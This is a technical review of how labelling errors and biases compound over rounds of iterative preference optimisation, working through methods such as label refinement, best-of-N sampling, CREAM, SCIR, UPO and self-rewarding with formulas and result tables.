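One of Meta's experiments showed how a habit can grow without biased labels. The team removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the policy imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Since many training prompts are conversations with earlier versions of the model,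 one version's habits could reach the next through the prompts, even with perfect labels. The experiment covers only one training run, so it shows growth within a round but not across several.

### Repairing the demonstrations instead of the model

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2025) comes closer to testing compounding. In most of its experiments, a small model supervised a larger one by writing the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then comparing the larger model's responses in every round. The small model's mistakes came from tasks it couldn't do well, so they were likely to recur, unlike random flips. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca).

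DPO brought little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning on any of the tasks, and sometimes made the model worse. The alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Let each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't trained on.
3. Have the labeller compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
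4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with those where the labeller is most confident.
5. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the revised dataset.

The split is there because a model would tend to repeat memorised mistakes on its own training prompts.

On the maths problems, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B, accuracy after each round was:

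| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

DPO lost accuracy in every round, even though each round used new labels on the latest responses. Bad labels are the likely cause, because DPO improved the same starting model when the comparisons came from a checker with access to the correct answers. A repeated bias in the labels would be expected to lower accuracy in this way. But a decline of 1.8 points on one task is modest evidence, and the optimisation itself may have contributed, since it moves the policy further from its starting point in every round.

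The noise-correcting losses didn't solve the problem. rDPO ended slightly below DPO, and the more conservative cDPO ended slightly above it. One would expect this order from systematic errors, because rDPO amplifies them.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* attributes DPO's failure to conflicting requirements for the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. The fine-tuned model had learned mistakes from bad demonstrations, so it needed large changes, which require a small $\beta$. A small $\beta$ worked best when comparisons were accurate, but it led to over-optimisation when they were unreliable, and then only a fairly large $\beta$ gave any improvement. Label refinement avoids this conflict because training on a repaired dataset can change the model a lot without maximising a flawed reward.

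The paper also argues that the demonstrations improve as long as the labeller picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true only under a further condition. Let $p$ be the probability that the labeller picks correctly when exactly one of the two answers is right. If every winning answer replaces its demonstration, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

$$p\,P(\text{new right, old wrong}) - (1-p)\,P(\text{new wrong, old right})$$

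The difference between the two probabilities equals the accuracy of the new answers minus that of the old ones. If the new answers are at least as accurate, any $p$ above one half is enough. If instead 80% of the demonstrations and 60% of the new answers are correct, independently of each other, $p$ has to exceed 73%.

The fine-tuned models outperformed the small model's demonstrations on all three tasks, so the condition probably held at first. The condition becomes harder to meet as the demonstrations improve, which may be why accuracy slipped in the fourth round. The comparisons were also necessary, because performance fell on every task when the team replaced demonstrations with new answers without comparing them.

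The team repeated the comparison with people and Llama 3 70B, using 1,000 general instructions. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain the machine learning method "random forest", described an unmapped forest. Another worker chose to replace that answer with the model's correct explanation. DPO and label refinement each received 1,000 new comparisons in each of two rounds, and GPT-4o judged the resulting models.

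Label refinement improved the model in both rounds. DPO improved slowly with a strong KL penalty, while with a weak one it improved quickly at first and then levelled off. However, the workers compared only responses from the DPO policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$. The runs with other values of $\beta$ reused those labels, so in the second round they trained on labels for another policy's responses, which may have limited their improvement.

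The human results most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and accurate comparisons. The workers were apparently better at comparing answers than at writing them, so the study is a weak test of what happens when people's comparisons are wrong. In the second round, the workers chose the model's answers over the existing demonstrations less often. The team suggests that the new answers may no longer have been reliably better, or may have become too complex to judge in under a minute.

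## Labels from reward models and from the model itself

Many developers collect a small set of human labels once, then use a reward model or the policy itself to label everything after that. The later rounds add many more labels but no new evidence about what people want.

### Stretching a small set of human labels

*Spread Preference Annotation* is a typical example. Kim and colleagues start with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B that has had no preference training and run DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs. This aligns the model only weakly, but its implicit reward can already rank new responses, so they use those rankings as labels for further training.

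Self-labelling can turn random errors into systematic ones. Suppose five of the 2,000 human-labelled pairs compare a plain, correct answer with a confident, wrong one, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. There is a 6% chance that at least three of the five labels favour the wrong answer. If the policy learns from that majority and then labels 1,000 similar pairs, it may get nearly all of them wrong. People with the same flip rate would get about 200 wrong, and the 800 correct labels would outweigh them. The policy may instead learn from the other human-labelled pairs to prefer correct answers, and its labels will then be more accurate than the ones it learned from.

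A bias shared by the human labellers is more likely to survive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when shared conditions shift raters' judgments in one direction on certain prompts, a reward model will probably learn the shift. In its example, the shift turns an even preference into a 53% preference for one response. The resulting reward gap is only 0.12, but three rounds of training at $\beta = 0.1$, with the same reward model and a reference model updated each round, would make the favoured response 37 times as probable as the other.

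Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distorted their scores, as did the order of the answers and the style of particular language models. A correction inside the reward model reduced the simpler biases with little labelled data and without making the scores less accurate overall, but it did little to reduce other biases.

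### Choosing the best of N responses

In many iterative methods, the policy writes $N$ responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest score becomes the chosen response. Suppose 1% of responses have a flaw that the scorer wrongly rewards, so they outscore all the others. The chosen response then has the flaw with probability $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 2% for $N = 2$, 15% for $N = 16$ and 47% for $N = 64$. Training on these pairs makes the flaw more common, so more than 1% of responses have it at the start of the next round.

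Ordinary random scoring errors are less of a problem, because pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one makes labels more reliable. If true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the scorer orders two random responses correctly 75% of the time, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 about 99% of the time. So a large $N$ is risky mainly when some bad responses get very high scores.

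*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice of $N$, the number of responses sampled per problem, in iterative DPO on maths problems. A verifier checks only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning can pass by luck. A problem enters the training data only if at least one response passes and at least one fails. Increasing $N$ therefore adds harder problems, where a passing response is more likely to be a lucky guess.

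To see how much more likely, let $f$ be the share of faulty responses that the verifier accepts, and suppose it accepts every correct one. If one response in $N$ passes, the $N-1$ rejected responses make up a share $1-f$ of all the faulty ones. The share of accepted responses that are faulty is then

$$\frac{f\,(N-1)}{1-f}$$

With $f = 3\%$, this is 3% when half of the responses pass, 22% when one in eight passes, and 46% when one in 16 passes.

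Human experts who rechecked accepted responses found a similar trend. They judged 28% faulty on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. The rise is less steep than in the formula, perhaps because the number of attempts is only a rough guide to the true pass rate. Two language models did the same check and found far fewer faults, 12% to 24% for one and 7% to 13% for the other, so a developer who audited the labels with either model would have greatly underestimated the share of faulty responses.

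It is less clear that a large $N$ produces worse models. After four rounds, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 21.7% on five maths benchmarks with $N = 2$ and 20.7% with $N = 16$. Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% with $N = 2$ and 57.8% with $N = 16$. When Rao and colleagues trained every Llama run on the same number of pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% for all values of $N$.

They also tested what happens when the verifier has wrong information, by replacing 20% of the reference answers with "0". This test included their own method, PACE, which starts with only two responses. If both fail, PACE shows the model a failed attempt and the reference answer, and asks for a corrected solution. It then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps it only if the remaining reasoning leads the model to the same answer again. Llama's average accuracy was:

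| Round | Best of 2 | Best of 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% |

The search found answers matching the false "0" in 28.1% of cases with 16 responses and 4.3% with two, yet the run with two responses lost far more accuracy. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training pairs, but the corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, from 4,221 to 3,722. That seems too little to explain the loss, so the cause remains unclear.

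The steady decline with two responses looks like compounding, although the errors, unlike random label flips, were in the reference answers and all gave the same number. PACE held up best, probably because sound reasoning rarely leads to a false "0". But it needs a reference answer, so it can't be used to judge which of two pieces of advice is more helpful, for example.

### CREAM and agreement between successive models

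With self-labelling there is usually no reference answer to check against. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, instead compare each model's rankings with those of its predecessor. The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the starting model on about 3,400 human-written examples.
2. Have the current model write five responses to each prompt.
3. Rank them by the current model's implicit reward, measured relative to the starting model.
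4. Rank the same responses with the previous model.
5. For each prompt, find the share of the ten possible pairs that both models put in the same order. Average this share over all prompts to get the agreement rate $C$.
6. Pair the current model's top response with its bottom one, and train on the softened label.

The loss in the last step is

$$C\,\ell(m) + (1-C)\,\ell(-m)$$

which is cDPO's label smoothing with $1-C$ in place of the flip rate. At $C = 0.9$, the best margin is 2.20. The idea is that the ranking of two equally good responses will vary randomly between rounds, so low agreement is a sign that the labels deserve less confidence. But $C$ is a single number for the whole round. Every pair gets the same smoothing, and the method doesn't single out the doubtful ones.

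Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with plain self-labelling, with a smoothing rate tuned by hand, and with an external reward model that also had access to the benchmarks' training labels. The table shows average accuracy on five question-answering and maths benchmarks:

| Model and labels | After fine-tuning | Preference round 1 | Preference round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain self-labelling | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
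| Llama-2, hand-tuned smoothing | 49.4% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2, external labels | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, plain self-labelling | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, hand-tuned smoothing | 80.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, external labels | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

The Llama-2 results are good evidence that self-labelling errors can compound. The model lost 9 points with plain self-labelling and gained 10 with external labelling. Both runs used the same starting model and training procedure and were scored on correct answers rather than a judge's preferences, so the labels are the likely cause of the difference.

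Llama-3 took longer to deteriorate. After five preference rounds, plain self-labelling had fallen to 68.6%, while CREAM was still at 82.7% after peaking at 83.7% in the third round. No run used external labels over those extra rounds, so prolonged optimisation may account for some of the decline.

For Llama-2, the hand-tuned smoothing rate did almost as well as CREAM, so nearly all of CREAM's benefit came from smoothing rather than from measuring agreement. Measuring agreement mattered more for Llama-3, where CREAM ended 2.1 points ahead of the hand-tuned rate. CREAM's gain on Llama-2 was much smaller than the gain from external labels.

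Successive models can agree on labels that are wrong. In later rounds, Llama-3's agreement rate was between 0.81 and 0.92, but the models ranked no more than 70% of test pairs correctly. If both figures applied to the same 100 pairs, each model would mislabel at least 30. At an agreement rate of 0.92, the two models would disagree on only eight pairs, so both would mislabel at least 22 of the same pairs.

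The current model learned from its predecessor's labels, so the two are likely to agree often. If a model learned nothing in a round, it would agree with its predecessor completely, $C$ would be 1, and the next round would use the labels without smoothing.

In the first preference round, $C$ averaged only 0.39 for Llama-3, which puts the best margin at −0.45, so training slightly favours the response that the current model ranked last. This happens because the previous model in that round is the starting model, whose implicit reward is zero for every response. CREAM ranks by the starting model's raw probabilities instead, so it compares two different kinds of score.

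Wang and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable. Llama-3 improved in that round, and by more than with plain self-labelling. If the loss was as printed, the first round's labels probably contained little information about quality.

They also tried measuring agreement with the external reward model instead of the previous model. After one round, Llama-2 averaged 50.2% with this change, compared with 48.8% without it, while Llama-3's score hardly changed.

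### Two judges in the same model

A model can also judge the same pair twice in one round, once through a grading prompt and once through its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on its own prompted judgments and found that the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as two coin tosses would. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with known answers, the prompted judgments were right only about half the time.

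If two judges make independent errors and have accuracies $a$ and $b$, the probability that they are right when they agree is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two judges are right 70% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are right 78% of the time. If the second judge is only guessing, this falls to 70%, the same as the first judge alone. Zhou and colleagues found that, in practice, the labels on which their judges agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone.

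The method, SCIR, uses this agreement in two ways. It runs DPO only on pairs where both judges currently rank the same response higher, and it updates the labels at every training step. A second loss term reduces the difference between the two judges' predictions when at least one has a confidence above 70%. SCIR also averages over four judging prompts, with the responses in both orders, and subtracts a penalty for length.

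The second loss term makes agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct, because judges trained to agree may also share mistakes. That doesn't seem to have happened on the test pairs. For instruction-tuned Mistral, the accuracy of agreed labels rose over the rounds with SCIR but gradually fell under ordinary self-labelling.

The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, starting from the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, were:

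| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

Surprisingly, SCIR beat a strong external reward model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the external model was less accurate on responses unlike its training data. Either the agreement filter or the loss term that aligns the judges was enough to keep most of the third round's gain. When they repeated that round, the win rate was 22.4% without the filter and 22.7% without the loss term.

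A length bias can build up under ordinary self-labelling, as it did with the instruction-tuned Mistral. Over three rounds, its average response became 85% longer. Its plain win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4% overall, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell back to 24.0%.

### UPO and uncertainty from dropout

Uncertainty-enhanced preference optimisation (UPO) gives the job of finding doubtful labels to a separate classifier, the estimator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, first train a policy, a reward model and the estimator on labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The estimator predicts whether the chosen response in a pair really is the better one. Each round then has four steps:

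1. The policy writes at least four responses to each new prompt.
2. The reward model ranks them, and responses from the top half form pairs with responses from the bottom half. Six responses give nine pairs.
3. The estimator judges each pair ten times, with dropout switching off a different random part of the network each time.
4. UPO samples pairs for training, favouring those on which the ten predictions agree.

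Uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the ten predictions. If all ten predictions are 0.6, the uncertainty is zero, even though the predicted preference is nearly even. If five are 0.95 and five are 0.25, the average is still 0.6, but the uncertainty is 0.29, so UPO is less likely to pick the pair.

Ten predictions of 0.05 also give zero uncertainty, even though the estimator is confident that the label is wrong. The printed sampling rule uses only the uncertainty, so it would treat this pair as fully reliable. The estimator may miss the reward model's errors because both were trained on the same labels.

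UPO then smooths the labels of the sampled pairs:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(m) + \alpha\,\ell(-m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{P+1}$$

Here $P$ is the pair's sampling probability. This formula can't be right as printed, because $P$ is at most 1, so $\alpha$ is at least one half and the reversed label gets at least as much weight as the recorded one. With 1,000 equally reliable pairs, $P$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.999, which would reverse almost every label.

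Wang and colleagues intend the opposite, since they explain that a lower $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on the recorded label. Rescaling $P$ would fix the formula only if reliable pairs got values well above 1. A value of 9, for example, gives $\alpha = 0.1$. Their experiments probably used a correction like this, because setting $\alpha$ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate only from 13.0% to 12.7%. If $\alpha$ had been close to 1, setting it to zero would have reversed the direction of training.

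Removing the estimator had a larger effect, lowering the same win rate to 10.8%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary DPO. So choosing pairs mattered more than smoothing their labels. In a separate check on pairs with known labels, uncertainty sampling reduced the share of wrong labels by more than 20% compared with random sampling, but by only about 3% compared with taking the pair with the largest reward gap, which needs no estimator.

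Repeating the process brought little improvement. GPT-4 compared each version of Zephyr-7B with the fine-tuned starting model on 805 prompts. DPO on the original pairs had a win rate of 66.4%, and UPO had 69.9%, 71.5% and 70.2% after its three rounds. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the rise and fall between rounds could be chance. A single DPO run on the pairs from all stages reached 70.4%. UPO may keep self-labelling from doing harm, but no comparable table shows results by round without the estimator.

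### When the reward is the model's own probability

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that in one form of self-rewarding, dependence on the starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. Their reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, so a response scores highly simply because the model already tends to give it. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that early mistakes will disappear.

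Putting this reward into the closed-form solution for KL-penalised training gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

This is the update in their proof. Their stated objective has $1/\beta$ where the proof has $\beta$, but the two agree at $\beta = 1$.

At $\beta = 1$, every round squares the odds between two answers. If the model starts with a 60% probability for the wrong four-minute egg answer, the probabilities become:

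| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have reached 96% in the same way. This reward doubles the log-odds in every round, whereas a reward model with a constant bias adds the same amount to them each time.

Sharpening can still make a model more accurate on average. Suppose that, of two possible answers, the one the model finds more probable is right on 70% of prompts and always starts with a probability of 60%. At first, 54% of the model's sampled answers are right. After three rounds, 68% are right, because the model gives the more probable answer almost every time. On the other 30% of prompts, it almost never gives the right answer. Accuracy can't exceed 70%, since raising probabilities to a power doesn't change which answer is most probable. Accuracy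 would therefore rise early and then plateau, a pattern that Fu and colleagues note in earlier experiments.

Their theorem is about confidence. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, this share is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

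$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,q^{\,T-1}}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{cn}}$$

The bound depends on the starting model through $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of $1/p$, where $p is the probability the model gives its most likely response. $\kappa_0$ is large when these probabilities are low. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The second term shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so the effect of $\kappa_0$ fades. The bound doesn't depend on whether the most likely response is correct. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds make the model more consistent with its own confident outputs, and don't aim at an external preference.

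Even for confidence, adding any number of rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the second term is therefore never larger than the first.

The theorem also assumes that $\beta$ is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 samples per round and a constant of one, $\beta$ is 0.01 and each update raises the probabilities to the 101st power. A wrong answer that starts at 60% then reaches almost 100% in the first round.
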